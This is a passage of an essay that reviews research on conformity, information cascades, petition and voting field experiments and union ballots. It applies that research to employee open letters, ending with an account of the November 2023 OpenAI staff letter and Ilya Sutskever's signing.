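In *Culture and Conformity*, Bond and Smith (1996) combined the results of 133 line-judgment experiments involving 4,627 participants in 17 countries. Conformity was higher in countries whose cultures put the group before the individual, and in the United States it had fallen since the 1950s. Perrin and Spencer could not reproduce Asch's result with British students around 1980, and Lalancette and Standing found no conformity in a variant with Canadian students. Researchers had attributed such variation to the Vietnam War, student activism or the Falklands War. Bond and Smith pointed out that most of these explanations were proposed after the results were known, and that one of Asch's own estimates had a margin of error of plus or minus ten percentage points.

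More recent experiments have found error rates close to Asch's. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) tested 210 people on the campus of the University of Bern, with five confederates in each group, and found an error rate of 33%. They also cite a 2019 experiment with 95 students in Bosnia and Herzegovina that found a rate of 35%.

Franzen and Mader paid half of their participants one Swiss franc for each correct answer. The paid group's error rate was 25%, so even this small payment reduced conformity, but most of it remained. Other studies of payment have had mixed results. In a 1996 experiment by Baron and colleagues, a chance to win $20 for accuracy cut conformity by about half when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. Bhanot and Williamson (2020) showed 391 people the most popular answer to trivia questions, and paying them for correct answers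 made them choose it more often.

These results are consistent with each other if people who badly want to be right rely on their own judgment when a question is easy and on the group when it is hard. Most employees would find it hard to judge whether a board had good reason to fire its chief executive. Higher stakes might therefore make an employee who knows little about the dispute more likely to follow her colleagues, even if none of them pressures her.

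Franzen and Mader also asked five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics. 72% of participants said that trade unions should have more power when the confederates said so, compared with 29% when the confederates said the opposite. Across the five questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points. If nobody was defying the group on purpose, 38% of people would have given whichever answer the group gave.

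The questions were mild, and many participants had probably never thought much about them. An engineer who has spent a year objecting to a military contract should be harder to persuade. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (Mallinson and Hatemi, 2018) used a politically charged local issue instead. Of the participants who discussed it face to face for 30 to 45 minutes, 38% changed their opinion, compared with 8% of those who only received written information that contradicted their view. The study had just 58 participants, and some may have changed their minds because they heard a good argument.

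### Cascades when only accuracy pays

People also copy each other when they have nothing to gain from approval. *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) tested the cascade model with two urns containing different mixes of colored balls. The experimenters picked an urn without saying which. Each participant privately saw one ball drawn from it, heard the earlier guesses, and then publicly guessed which urn it was. Anderson and Holt paid people only for guessing correctly. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where they were possible.

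Hung and Plott (2001) repeated the experiment in *Information Cascades*, added a version that rewarded participants for matching others, and again saw many cascades. A workplace probably mixes rewards for being right with rewards for matching others, since an employee wants to be right about the dispute but also wants to be on the same side as her team.

Participants in these experiments knew exactly how reliable everyone's information was, whereas an employee looking at a list of signatures has to guess which signers are well informed. Experience may help with that. Alevy, Haigh and List (2007) ran a cascade experiment with traders from the Chicago Board of Trade and found that the traders were better than students at judging the quality of the information behind other people's choices, and less likely to end up in a cascade on the wrong answer. Senior engineers might have a similar advantage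 in a dispute about whether a model is safe to release, but not necessarily in one about what happened in a board meeting.

### Criticizing a dissenter to look sincere

In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (2009), Willer, Kuwabara and Macy tested whether people who go along with a group also criticize those who don't. They gave each of 52 students three cups of the same non-alcoholic wine, one with vinegar added. Each student saw ratings on a computer from four simulated tasters, who praised one of the two plain cups and rated the other below the cup with vinegar. After the student gave a rating, a fifth simulated taster rated the two plain cups the same.

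About half the students (27) rated the second wine below the first. The students then graded each other's tasting ability. Those who had gone along with the group graded the lone dissenter lower than the other tasters if everyone would see the grades, but higher if the grades were private. Students who had not gone along favored the dissenter in both cases.

In a second experiment, with 76 students, the group praised a deliberately nonsensical essay attributed to a Harvard philosopher. Students who read it privately gave it about a C-minus on average, while those who saw the group's praise gave it about a B. As before, those who went along with the group marked down the lone critic in public, but in private they graded the critic about the same as everyone else.

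In both experiments, the public and private grades came from different students, so the researchers inferred the mismatch by comparing groups rather than observing anyone criticize a person they had privately praised. The students also gave up nothing by criticizing. In a pilot with 18 students, the simulated tasters praised the vinegar wine itself, and the real students refused to go along. False enforcement may therefore require some doubt about who is right, unless the pressure is strong.

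In a third experiment, 45 students read about someone who had publicly praised the nonsense essay, and guessed what he privately thought of it. They guessed a higher private rating if he had also given a critic of the essay a low competence score. So criticizing a dissenter can make a person look sincere, but it doesn't always. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2017) argue in *Faking It Is Hard to Do* that audiences often suspect the motives of people who enforce a norm without having been given the job. They conclude that many norms may be enforced less than their supporters would like, because few people have a good excuse to step in. An employee whom the organizers have asked to collect signatures has that excuse, but people may suspect the motives of a colleague who starts questioning non-signers on his own.

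### How dissenters change a group

In the experiments described so far, one person faces a group. The French psychologist Serge Moscovici asked what happens when a few people disagree with a majority and hold to their position. As Bond and Smith summarize his argument, people facing a majority mostly agree in public but keep their own opinion. Moscovici thought that minorities could do the reverse and change what people privately think.

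Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux (1969) showed groups of six women 36 blue slides and asked them to name the color. Two women in each experimental group were confederates. When both called every slide green, the other four said "green" 8.4% of the time. When they called only two-thirds of the slides green, that fell to 1.3%, hardly more than in groups without confederates. The women in some groups then sorted ambiguous blue-green colors privately. Those who had heard the consistent minority called more of these colors green, and the shift was larger among those who had never said "green" in front of the group.

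A minority of two changed people's stated answers far less than Asch's majorities did, but it had some effect on their perception. Its influence also depended on consistency. Three safety researchers who make the same objection at every meeting may be changing more minds than their colleagues' public behavior suggests, though an experiment on color perception is weak evidence for that.

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, studied whether dissent makes people think better, even when the dissenter is wrong. Nemeth and Kwan (1987) showed people strings of letters and asked which word they noticed first. Most read the capital letters forwards. The researchers then told them that either most of the others or just one had read the word backwards. On new strings, people who thought the majority had read backwards read backwards more and forwards less. People who thought only one person had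 done so tried reading in both directions and found more words overall.

Managers sometimes try to get this benefit safely by appointing a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the group. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared three kinds of devil's advocate with a person who really disagreed. People came up with more and better solutions with the real dissenter than with any of the three. In related work, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. One explanation is that people don't have to wonder why an appointed critic disagrees.

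Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found something similar with 201 employees and managers, who worked in groups of three and chose what further information to read before making a business decision. Groups whose members all preferred the same option mostly picked material that supported it. Including someone who really preferred another option reduced this bias more than using a devil's advocate did. This is some of the more relevant laboratory evidence for companies because working adults made the decisions.

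A group may benefit from a dissenter without liking him. Schachter (1951) set up student clubs to discuss how to treat a juvenile delinquent, and planted three people in each. One agreed with the group from the start, another disagreed but gradually came round, and the third held out. When members ranked who they wanted to keep in the club, the holdout came last. They also tended to give him the dullest committee work. The person who came round was about as popular as the one who had agreed throughout. An employee who at first refuses to sign a petition may therefore be able to avoid most of the rejection by signing later.

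People who privately agree with a dissenter react differently from the majority. Asch's participants felt warmly toward the ally who gave correct answers and said he had given them confidence, although they denied that he was the reason they held out. Dissenters can easily see that they are unpopular with the majority, but they may never learn that people who kept quiet are grateful to them.

### Are these effects stronger or weaker at work?

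Asch's participants gave in 37% of the time, but this doesn't mean that 37% of a letter's opponents will sign it. His participants could forget about the task after 20 minutes, whereas an AI researcher who refuses to sign may have to work with the signers for years. Only 15 of the experiments that Bond and Smith collected used people who weren't students. Asch also told his confederates not to stare at the participant, argue with him or act surprised, and people collecting signatures don't follow such rules.

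All of this suggests that pressure at work should be stronger, but the evidence on friendship is mixed. At one of the three colleges where Asch worked, the confederates often knew the participant and were sometimes friends. Students there gave in 33% of the time, compared with 43% and 39% at the other two, but the differences were not statistically significant. Asch thought these students felt the conflict most deeply. Their college also made a point of teaching independence, which may have offset the effect of knowing the others. In Japan, one study found much more conformity among friends than among strangers, while another that compared different kinds of relationship did not find the predicted differences.

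Employees also have advantages that Asch's participants lacked. They know their own field, and they can ask for reasons, look for documents or wait a day. They also don't have to answer at all, at least until nearly everyone else has signed.

In Asch's experiment, one ally who disagreed with the group out loud was enough to remove most of the pressure to conform. Employees can also talk in private, where a colleague might admit over lunch that he thinks a letter is wrong but signed it anyway. His admission gives an employee who doubted her own judgment a good reason to trust it. But if she worries about being the only person on the team who hasn't signed, it doesn't change her situation.

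## Field studies of petitions, protests and ballots

Outside the laboratory, researchers have studied people deciding whether to sign a petition, join a protest or unionize their workplace. Other people's choices affected these decisions too, but often by only a few percentage points. In one large experiment, people became less likely to act when they learned that more of their peers planned to.

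### Watching one person sign

In an early study, Helson, Blake and Mouton (1958) had students watch someone who was secretly working for the researchers sign or refuse to sign a petition before being asked to sign it themselves. Students signed more readily if that person had signed. *Racial Attitudes and the Action of Negro- and White-Background Figures* (1963) describes a similar experiment in which half the participants watched a Black student and half watched a white student. Participants' racial attitudes seemed to matter little, and the situation generally mattered more than participants' personal characteristics.

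Employees rarely see anyone refuse to sign a staff letter. Part of the effect in these experiments may have come from seeing someone refuse, which showed that saying no was acceptable. If so, an employee who turns down an organizer in front of the team could help other reluctant colleagues more than one who quietly doesn't sign.

### Showing people the count

In *Social information and political participation on the internet*, Margetts, John and colleagues (2011) asked 668 people whether they would sign six petitions on international issues such as whaling and climate change. A control group of 173 saw no signature counts. The other 495 saw two petitions with more than a million signatures, two with between 100 and a million, and two with fewer than 100. The researchers could use real counts because they had found several petitions on each issue.

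People were willing to sign 61.5% of the time when they saw no signature count and 66.7% of the time when they saw one above a million. Medium counts raised willingness to sign by 1.9 percentage points and small ones lowered it by 0.9, but both differences could easily be due to chance. None of the counts had a clear effect on whether people donated part of their fee to the cause. Whether someone already agreed with a petition mattered far more than the count.

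Margetts and colleagues suggested there may be a tipping point at around a million signatures. That number is of little use in a company of 770 people, where employees are more likely to think about the share who have signed. The same paper cites a charity experiment in which people who learned that 64% of others had given were 2.3 percentage points more likely to give than people who heard 46%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

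The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt and his colleagues tested whether early signatures attract later ones. In an experiment published in 2014, they took 200 new petitions on Change.org and added 12 signatures to a random half. According to the State University of New York, 66% of the boosted petitions gained at least one more signature, compared with 52% of the others. The boosted petitions gained an average of 2.32 signatures and the others 1.74, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

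Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues then ran a larger test, reported in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (2016). They posted 400 similar petitions about economic inequality and started each with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from real supporters. Most later signatures came from people who signed many of the petitions, including one who signed 321. Excluding those people, petitions that began with 5 signatures gained an average of 0.47 more signatures, and those that began with 59 gained an average of 0.81. This is a gain of about one later signature for every 150 added at the start.

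This test measured only the effect of the signature count. The starting signatures came from people the readers didn't know, and they were too few to get a petition onto the site's list of popular ones. Real signers can also tell their friends about a letter. So if a staff letter grows quickly, it is probably much more because signers are recruiting colleagues than because the total impresses people.

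Most petitions attract few signatures. Margetts and colleagues found that only 5% of 2,000 petitions on the British prime minister's website in 2009 reached the 500 signatures needed for an official reply. In *How digital design shapes political participation* (2018), Hale, John, Margetts and Yasseri recorded hourly signature counts for 19,789 petitions on the site that replaced it. Yasseri, Hale and Margetts used similar hourly data in *Rapid rise and decay in petition signing* (2017) to study how petitions grow. They found that more than 99% of the British petitions failed to reach 10,000 signatures, and that a petition's success or failure was practically settled after a day or two.

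A petition that appeals to many people will do well both on its first day and afterwards, so a fast start doesn't prove that early signatures caused later ones. The British site later provided a better test when it began listing trending petitions on its homepage. *Investigating Political Participation and Social Information Using Big Data*, an earlier version of the 2018 paper, reports that the list had no statistically significant effect on the overall number of signatures but did shift signatures toward petitions that were already popular.

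### Friends' faces on Facebook

An experiment on Facebook during the 2010 US congressional elections tested the influence of friends, whereas the petition experiments showed people what strangers had done. According to Scientific American, about 60 million users saw a message encouraging them to vote, with an "I Voted" button, a count of people who had clicked it, and pictures of up to six friends who had clicked it. About 611,000 users saw the same message without the pictures, and a similar number saw no message.

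Bond et al. (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, report that 20.04% of people who saw friends' faces with the message clicked the "I Voted" button, compared with 17.96% of those who saw the message alone. Both groups could see how many people had clicked in total, so the faces account for the difference of about two percentage points.

The researchers also checked public voting records and found that the message with faces raised turnout by about 0.4 percentage points, while the message alone had no measurable effect. The faces had about five times as much effect on people saying they had voted as on people voting. Presumably, the faces prompted some people who would have voted anyway to say so. Similarly, when a slogan spreads among employees during a dispute, many more people may post it than change what they are prepared to do.

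Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election. They tried to separate the effect of a banner at the top of the page, which named friends who had voted, from that of posts further down about friends voting. Together the two raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.44. The estimated effects were 0.12 points for the banner and 0.10 for the posts, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

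The banner also affected people's friends. Each close friend assigned to see it made a person about 0.10 percentage points more likely to vote, whether or not that person saw it too. People had about five close friends on average, so the researchers estimated that the banner brought out two friends for every person it brought out directly. In 2010, too, the effect spread only between friends who interacted often and probably knew each other offline.

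These effects are small, but each came from one online message on one day, and about 74% of the people in the 2012 study would have voted anyway. An employee, by contrast, may hear about a letter from the same five teammates all weekend. The Facebook results suggest that those teammates will influence her more than hundreds of names she doesn't recognize, but can't show by how much.

### When a larger crowd keeps people at home

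Models of protest often assume that people are more willing to join when they expect higher turnout. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) found the opposite in Hong Kong, where supporters of democracy marched every July 1.

A week before the 2016 march, the researchers asked students at one university whether they planned to go and what share of the other students in the study they thought planned to. Students earned a small payment for accurate guesses. The actual share was 17%. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students this figure. Two weeks after the march, 1,234 students reported whether they had gone.

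Students who had guessed too low now expected turnout among the others to be about 4.5 percentage points higher, and those who had guessed too high expected it to be about 9.5 points lower. The table shows how many in each group marched, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Students' first guess | Not told the true figure | Told the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
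| Too high | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

Students who learned that the march would be more popular than they thought became less likely to go, and those who learned that it would be less popular became more likely to go. Only 37 students marched, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. The drop was only weakly significant, while the rise was much clearer. Students reported their own attendance, but any who wanted to please the researchers would probably have claimed to have marched after hearing that the march was popular, which would have produced the opposite pattern.

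Cantoni and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The first is free riding, since students who stay home share the benefits of a successful march. The second is that students thought the government was more likely to crack down on a large march. The third is that joining a small march is a stronger sign of commitment. In support of the third explanation, students who marched after learning that turnout would be low had friends with stronger views against the authorities than the friends of other marchers.

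Free riding can make people less likely to act as support grows. Suppose, for example, that a team of 20 is considering a letter that will succeed if at least ten of them sign. Success is worth 10 units to one engineer whether or not she signs, and she loses 1 unit by signing. Signing is then worthwhile only if there is more than a 10% chance that exactly nine of her 19 colleagues will sign, making hers the deciding signature.

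- If each colleague has a 30% chance of signing, the chance that she decides the outcome is about 5%, so she doesn't sign.
- If each has a 50% chance, it is about 18%, so she signs.
- If each has an 80% chance, it is about 0.1%, so she doesn't sign.

Good news about support makes her decide to sign in the second case and decide against it in the third. But suppose her teammates can see who has signed, and she would lose 2 units of their goodwill by refusing. She then signs in all three cases, because she loses less by signing than by refusing.

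Free riding should therefore outweigh conformity when success benefits everyone, the action is costly, the target seems likely to be reached without one more person, and nobody will notice who stayed away. Nobody will notice one student missing from a march of tens of thousands, but people will notice an employee missing from a list of 747 names out of 770. If people keep signing a letter that already has far more signatures than it needs, free riding can't be the main influence on them. They may feel pressure, want to be counted, or expect a benefit that only signers will get. If signing stalls just after a letter seems sure to succeed, some of those who haven't signed may be supporters who saw no need to.

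Cantoni and colleagues expect their result to hold mainly in long-running movements whose smaller protests the authorities tolerate. They expect the opposite in one-off uprisings that either bring down a government or get crushed. By analogy, free riding should be more common in a series of letters about military contracts than in a single threat to resign by the end of the week. Cantoni and colleagues also cite studies from Chile, Russia and Africa in which contact with other protesters, or technology that made contact easier, increased turnout. In those studies, people may have learned when and where to protest as well as how many others were going.

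Taking part once can also lead people to take part again. Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2020), in *Persistent Political Engagement*, used indirect payments to get some Hong Kong students to attend one protest. Those students were more likely to attend another a year later, although their political beliefs hadn't changed. Similarly, an employee who signs every letter that circulates may have picked up a habit or joined a group of friends, without caring more about the issues than before.

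### Union cards and secret ballots

None of these studies compares what people sign in front of colleagues with how they vote in secret. The closest comparison comes from Canada, where provinces have switched between two ways of recognizing a union.

Under both card check and mandatory vote systems, organizers ask workers to sign membership cards and then apply to a labor board. Under card check, the board recognizes the union without a vote if enough workers have signed, typically 50 to 55%. Under a mandatory vote, the cards only qualify the union for a secret ballot, which it must then win.

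Johnson (2001), in *Card Check or Mandatory Representation Vote?*, studied nine provinces from 1978 to 1996. Only some provinces changed their rules during that time, so she could control for lasting differences between provinces and for trends within each one. Mandatory votes reduced the success rate of applications by about nine percentage points.

British Columbia replaced card check with mandatory votes for union certification in 1984, then returned to card check in 1993. Riddell (2004), in *Union Certification Success under Voting versus Card-Check Procedures*, examined more than 6,500 cases in the province's private sector. The success rate fell by an average of 19 points under mandatory votes and rose by about the same amount after card check returned. A long decline in workers' interest in unions couldn't easily explain the recovery.

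The drop has two main explanations. One is that ballots remove peer pressure. Johnson notes that workers may find it hard to express their real opinion when a coworker asks them to sign, so cards may overstate support. The Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, makes this argument against card check. The other explanation is that ballots give employers time to apply their own pressure. Under card check, organizers can sign up a majority before management knows about the campaign. Harney's *Balancing Act*, a report for a think tank that supports card check, cites workers' testimony that mandatory votes expose them to employer coercion.

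Evidence on employers' behavior favors the second explanation. Canadian employers have much less time to oppose a union than American employers, because votes take place within about five to seven working days of the application, compared with two to three months in the United States. But Riddell (2001), in *Union suppression and certification success*, found that their tactics were highly effective during British Columbia's years of mandatory votes, with effects comparable to American estimates. Riddell (2004) estimated that management opposition was about twice as effective under mandatory votes as under card check.

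That doesn't rule out peer pressure, which neither author measured directly. Researchers could look for it by studying only workplaces where management didn't campaign against the union. If success rates fell there too when a province introduced ballots, the likely reason would be that some workers had signed cards without really wanting the union.

The figures also can't be used to estimate how many signers were insincere. Suppose 23 of a company's 40 workers sign cards, and everyone votes. If three signers and all 17 non-signers vote no, the vote is tied at 20 and the union loses. Many unions could fail this way even though nearly all signers were sincere.

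Because signatures are visible, a staff letter can expose people to pressure from colleagues to sign and from managers not to. A secret ballot on the letter's demand would protect both supporters and opponents. But if management announced the ballot a week in advance, it could spend that week holding meetings and hinting at consequences. A ballot held at short notice and counted by someone both sides trust would leave less room for pressure from either side. It would still measure what people think, given the arguments they had heard by then.

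### Releasing signatures only at a set number

Organizers can also reduce signers' exposure while still collecting names. The simplest way is to let signers stay anonymous, as some recent staff letters have done. Another is the conditional design mentioned earlier, in which organizers publish the letter with a deadline and a target, such as 300 signatures. Employees sign through a website that checks where they work and hides their names, even from other signers. The website publishes all the names at once if the letter reaches the target in time, and deletes them if it doesn't.

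The organizers could also let each person choose their own minimum, and publish the largest group in which everyone's minimum is met. This would solve the problem in Granovetter's second crowd, which stalled after one person. All 100 people in that crowd would act if the other 99 did, so the website would publish all 100 names.

If the target is too low, the published list may be short enough for managers to retaliate against everyone on it, but if it is too high, the letter fails and nobody learns that 250 people agreed with it. The website also has to block fake signatures, because an opponent could add enough of them to reach the target early and expose the real signers. Employees also have to trust the website's operator not to leak the names.

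This design offers much less protection to employees who don't want to sign. A manager can still stand at someone's desk and ask her to sign, and once the names are published, everyone can see who didn't. Publishing only a verified total would protect those employees better but make a threat to resign less convincing.

There is little direct evidence on whether conditional signatures work, and no experiment appears to have compared them with ordinary ones at a company. The closest laboratory evidence comes from games in which a group earns a bonus if enough members give up some money. In *Organizing Groups for Collective Action* (1986), Dawes, Orbell and colleagues promised some groups a refund if too few people contributed, which is similar to deleting signatures when a letter falls short. The refund didn't clearly increase contributions, but a rule that made everyone pay if enough people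 volunteered did, and it removed the chance to free ride. Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker (1989) found that refunds helped in a different version of the game.

These results suggest that conditional signatures will help most when people are afraid to act alone, and much less when they hope others will act for them. But the games involved a few dollars, and fear of losing a job or a visa is surely stronger than fear of wasting a small contribution.

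### Information escrows

A conditional letter needs a text that people can read before signing, which doesn't suit an employee who has seen something wrong and doesn't know whether anyone else has. In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) proposed an escrow for such cases, with sexual harassment as a leading example. In an escrow, a third party holds something until agreed conditions are met.

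An engineer at an AI company might believe that a manager altered the results of a safety test. She could write down what she saw and give it to an outside body to hold until at least one other person complains about the same manager. The outside body seals and dates her account. If a second engineer later submits a complaint about the manager, the outside body sends both to the company's safety committee or a regulator at the same time. Until then, neither the manager nor the second engineer knows that the first complaint exists.

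Like a conditional letter, this removes the disadvantage of being first, and it also makes the complaints better evidence. People who sign an open letter can copy each other, but neither engineer could have copied the other, so if both describe the same altered results, they probably both saw them. That inference would fail if the two had agreed on a story beforehand, so the outside body would need to check whether they had.

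Callisto, an American nonprofit, has offered a matching system of this kind to survivors of sexual assault at colleges. The number of matches doesn't show how many users would have come forward anyway. A related method provides stronger evidence that protection encourages reporting. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau and colleagues (2023) surveyed workers at a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh about their managers. For a random group of workers, the survey automatically recorded some "no" answers as "yes", so a recorded complaint no longer proved that the worker had made one. After the researchers corrected for the added answers, reports of physical and sexual harassment were more than three times as high as with ordinary questions.

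Harassment may be better suited to an escrow than safety problems are. A harasser often has several victims, and each can name him. Two engineers worried about the same model might blame different managers or describe different faults, so nobody would match their complaints. Sometimes only one person has seen the evidence, and her warning could stay sealed while the company releases the model. She could ask the outside body to pass it on after a certain date even without a match, but she would then be complaining alone.

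## The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

OpenAI's staff signed the November 2023 letter under their own names, without an escrow or secret ballot. Most signed within a day, at the end of a weekend in which the company had three chief executives. For two years, outsiders knew about the signers' motives only from interviews, many of them anonymous. Sworn testimony followed because Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the company over its turn toward profit, and the case went to trial in 2026.

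### From the firing to the return

A nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI's business. Its six members were Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president), Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist), and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the outside directors fired Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman resigned within hours. Dawn's *Hundreds of OpenAI staff threaten exodus in support of ex-CEO* names three senior researchers who also left early in the dispute, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Madry and Szymon Sidor.

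The Information, citing a transcript, reported that at least two employees asked Sutskever at a company meeting after the firing whether it amounted to a "coup" or a "hostile takeover". On Saturday morning the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that the firing had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, safety or security practices. He blamed a "breakdown in communication" between Altman and the board.

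*Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023) collected the weekend's news reports. According to The Verge, the board agreed in principle on Saturday to resign and restore Altman, then wavered and missed a 5 p.m. deadline for averting mass resignations. Forbes reported that investors planned to threaten lawsuits and the loss of computing resources. On Saturday night the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff the company was "optimistic" that Altman and Brockman would return.

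Altman posted that he loved the OpenAI team, and Brockman and Murati replied with hearts. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team* called the exchange "the night of a hundred hearts" and reported that most employees publicly showed their support. A hundred people would have been about one employee in eight, which doesn't fit well with the report that most employees took part.

On Sunday Altman went to OpenAI's office on a guest pass to negotiate, while Murati and other executives pressed the board to take him back. That night the directors told staff he wasn't returning and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research unit at Microsoft, open to any OpenAI employee who wanted to join. WIRED's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit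 Unless Board Resigns* reported that some employees stayed up all night debating what to do, and that dozens posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people".

The letter came out on Monday morning. Staff demanded that all four remaining directors resign, that two new lead independent directors "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd" join the board, and that Altman and Brockman get their jobs back. The threat was slightly ambiguous. The signers first wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, then that they would do so "imminently" unless the board met their demands.

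Shear conceded on Monday that the board had handled the firing "very badly" and promised an independent investigation. The directors held out at first, and a person with knowledge of the negotiations told The Irish Times that the directors were prepared to test whether employees would really quit. The board settled on Tuesday, and Altman returned as chief executive.

The staff didn't get everything they asked for. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* pointed out that D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman and Brockman did not regain theirs, and the new board agreed to commission an investigation of the events. Taylor joined the board, but the other new director was the economist Lawrence Summers, not Hurd. The mass resignation never happened, so it is not known how many signers would have left.

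### Why the counts differ

WIRED first counted 490 signers, as recorded in Slashdot's *Nearly 500 OpenAI Employees Threaten To Quit Unless Board Resigns*. Tech Monitor (2023) reported 505 signers out of 700 employees, citing a post by the journalist Kara Swisher. FOX Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* also reported more than 500 signers but put the workforce at about 770. The Daily Beast's *OpenAI Co-Founder Is Very Sorry About Sam Altman's Shock Firing* reported roughly 650 signers out of 700 employees on Monday morning. The fullest public list of names is a copy with 702 signatures that The New York Times obtained. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Staffers Responsible for Safety Are Jumping Ship* later used that copy to look for people whose names were missing.

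The last column below divides each count by 770, whichever workforce figure the outlet used.

| Time on Monday, November 20 | Signatures | Source | Share of 770 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 490 | Slashdot | 64% |
| Swisher's post | 505 | Tech Monitor | 66% |
| Morning | About 650 | The Daily Beast | 84% |
| Surviving list, time unknown | 702 | Gizmodo | 91% |
| 5:10 p.m. Eastern | 738 | *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit* | 96% |
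| End of the day | 747 | The Irish Times | 97% |

The reported figures differ mostly because they were taken at different times, while people were still signing. The remaining difference comes from Swisher's figure for the size of the workforce, which must have been too low, since more than 700 people eventually signed. Her numbers imply that 72% of staff had signed when she reported, but the share was about 66%.

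Nobody outside the company fully checked the signatures. The Associated Press obtained a copy of the letter but could not confirm that every name belonged to an OpenAI employee. The Philadelphia Inquirer ran the AP's report as *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil*.

Much of the rise from 505 to 738 signatures may reflect when employees woke up rather than growing momentum. "More are signing as they wake up," an anonymous employee said on Monday, in a WIRED report reposted by AIPressRoom as *95 Percent of OpenAI Employees Threaten to Follow Sam Altman*. Someone who went to sleep on Sunday before the letter existed would have signed later even if she agreed with every word, so the order of signing is poor evidence of hesitation for this letter.

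### Who wrote it and who could see the names

Anonymous employees told Business Insider that a group of longtime staff with the most influence and equity drafted the letter. The drafters clearly had help, or at least information, from senior management, because they described what the "leadership team" had privately proposed to the board and how the directors had replied. An ordinary engineer could not have known this first-hand.

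The file name of an early leaked copy suggests that the letter was a Google Doc. If so, employees could probably read the list of names as it grew. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reported that Murati, Sutskever and several other leaders were among the first 500 or so signers. An employee who opened the letter on Monday would then have seen that much of the company's management had signed, and known that managers could see whether her own name was on the list.

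Murati's signature probably influenced employees more than most. She had been interim chief executive for two days and had dealt with the directors directly, so employees could reasonably take her signature as a sign that the board had no case. They didn't know that she had supplied much of the board's evidence. Sutskever later testified that most or all of the screenshots in his memo against Altman had come from her. Her signature didn't mean that she had no complaints about Altman. She may have thought that he managed people badly but that losing him would be worse.

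### How Ilya Sutskever came to sign

Sutskever was the letter's oddest signer, because he had voted for the firing and was one of the four directors the signers called on to resign. He has also explained himself more fully under oath than any other signer. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* contains part of his testimony from October 1, 2025, in Musk's lawsuit.

Ilya Sutskever testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, and had been waiting until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman. At the outside directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He thought the right response was to fire Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he worried about leaks.

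Sutskever badly misjudged how the staff would react to Altman's firing. Keach Hagey, author of a 2025 biography of Altman, wrote in The Wall Street Journal that Sutskever had expected employees to cheer. He later said under oath that he hadn't expected them to cheer, but hadn't expected them to feel strongly either way.

Over the following weekend, staff put increasing pressure on Sutskever to change sides, according to people who spoke anonymously to The Irish Times. The other directors discussed a proposal to merge OpenAI with its rival Anthropic, which would have taken over the leadership, and Sutskever was "very unhappy about it". At a meeting with the board, executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent. Sutskever said in his deposition that he could imagine extreme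 circumstances in which she would be right, but that he didn't think the situation was that extreme.

On Monday, shortly before the letter came out, Ilya Sutskever posted that he deeply regretted taking part in the board's actions. His account of why he signed has since been consistent. Observer reported that he described the reversal to the jury in May 2026 as a "Hail Mary" and said, "I felt that had I not done this, the company would be destroyed." Fortune (2026) summarized his reason the same way.

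Money is the obvious alternative explanation. In the deposition, Sutskever said he had not worried about losing his equity that Saturday, and his lawyer stopped him from saying what it was worth. At trial he put his stake at about $7 billion, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Those interests gave him some reason to describe his motives kindly, but not all of his testimony favored OpenAI. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reported that his testimony supported Musk's claim that Altman was the wrong person to lead such a company.

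Sutskever signed the letter but cannot have agreed with all of it. The signers told the board that it had "never provided any written evidence" for its allegations. Management had perhaps never received any, but Sutskever had written 52 pages of it. By signing, he also called the directors, himself included, incompetent. He still thought Altman had misled his executives, but he had come to want Altman back because he believed the company would not survive otherwise. His signature was not quite preference falsification, since he did want what the letter demanded, but it did not show that he believed in Altman.

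### What staff have said about pressure

Aschenbrenner's is the best-known account by a named employee of refusing to sign the letter despite pressure. He was not under oath and had a grievance against the company when he gave it, but nobody seems to have contradicted him on this point.

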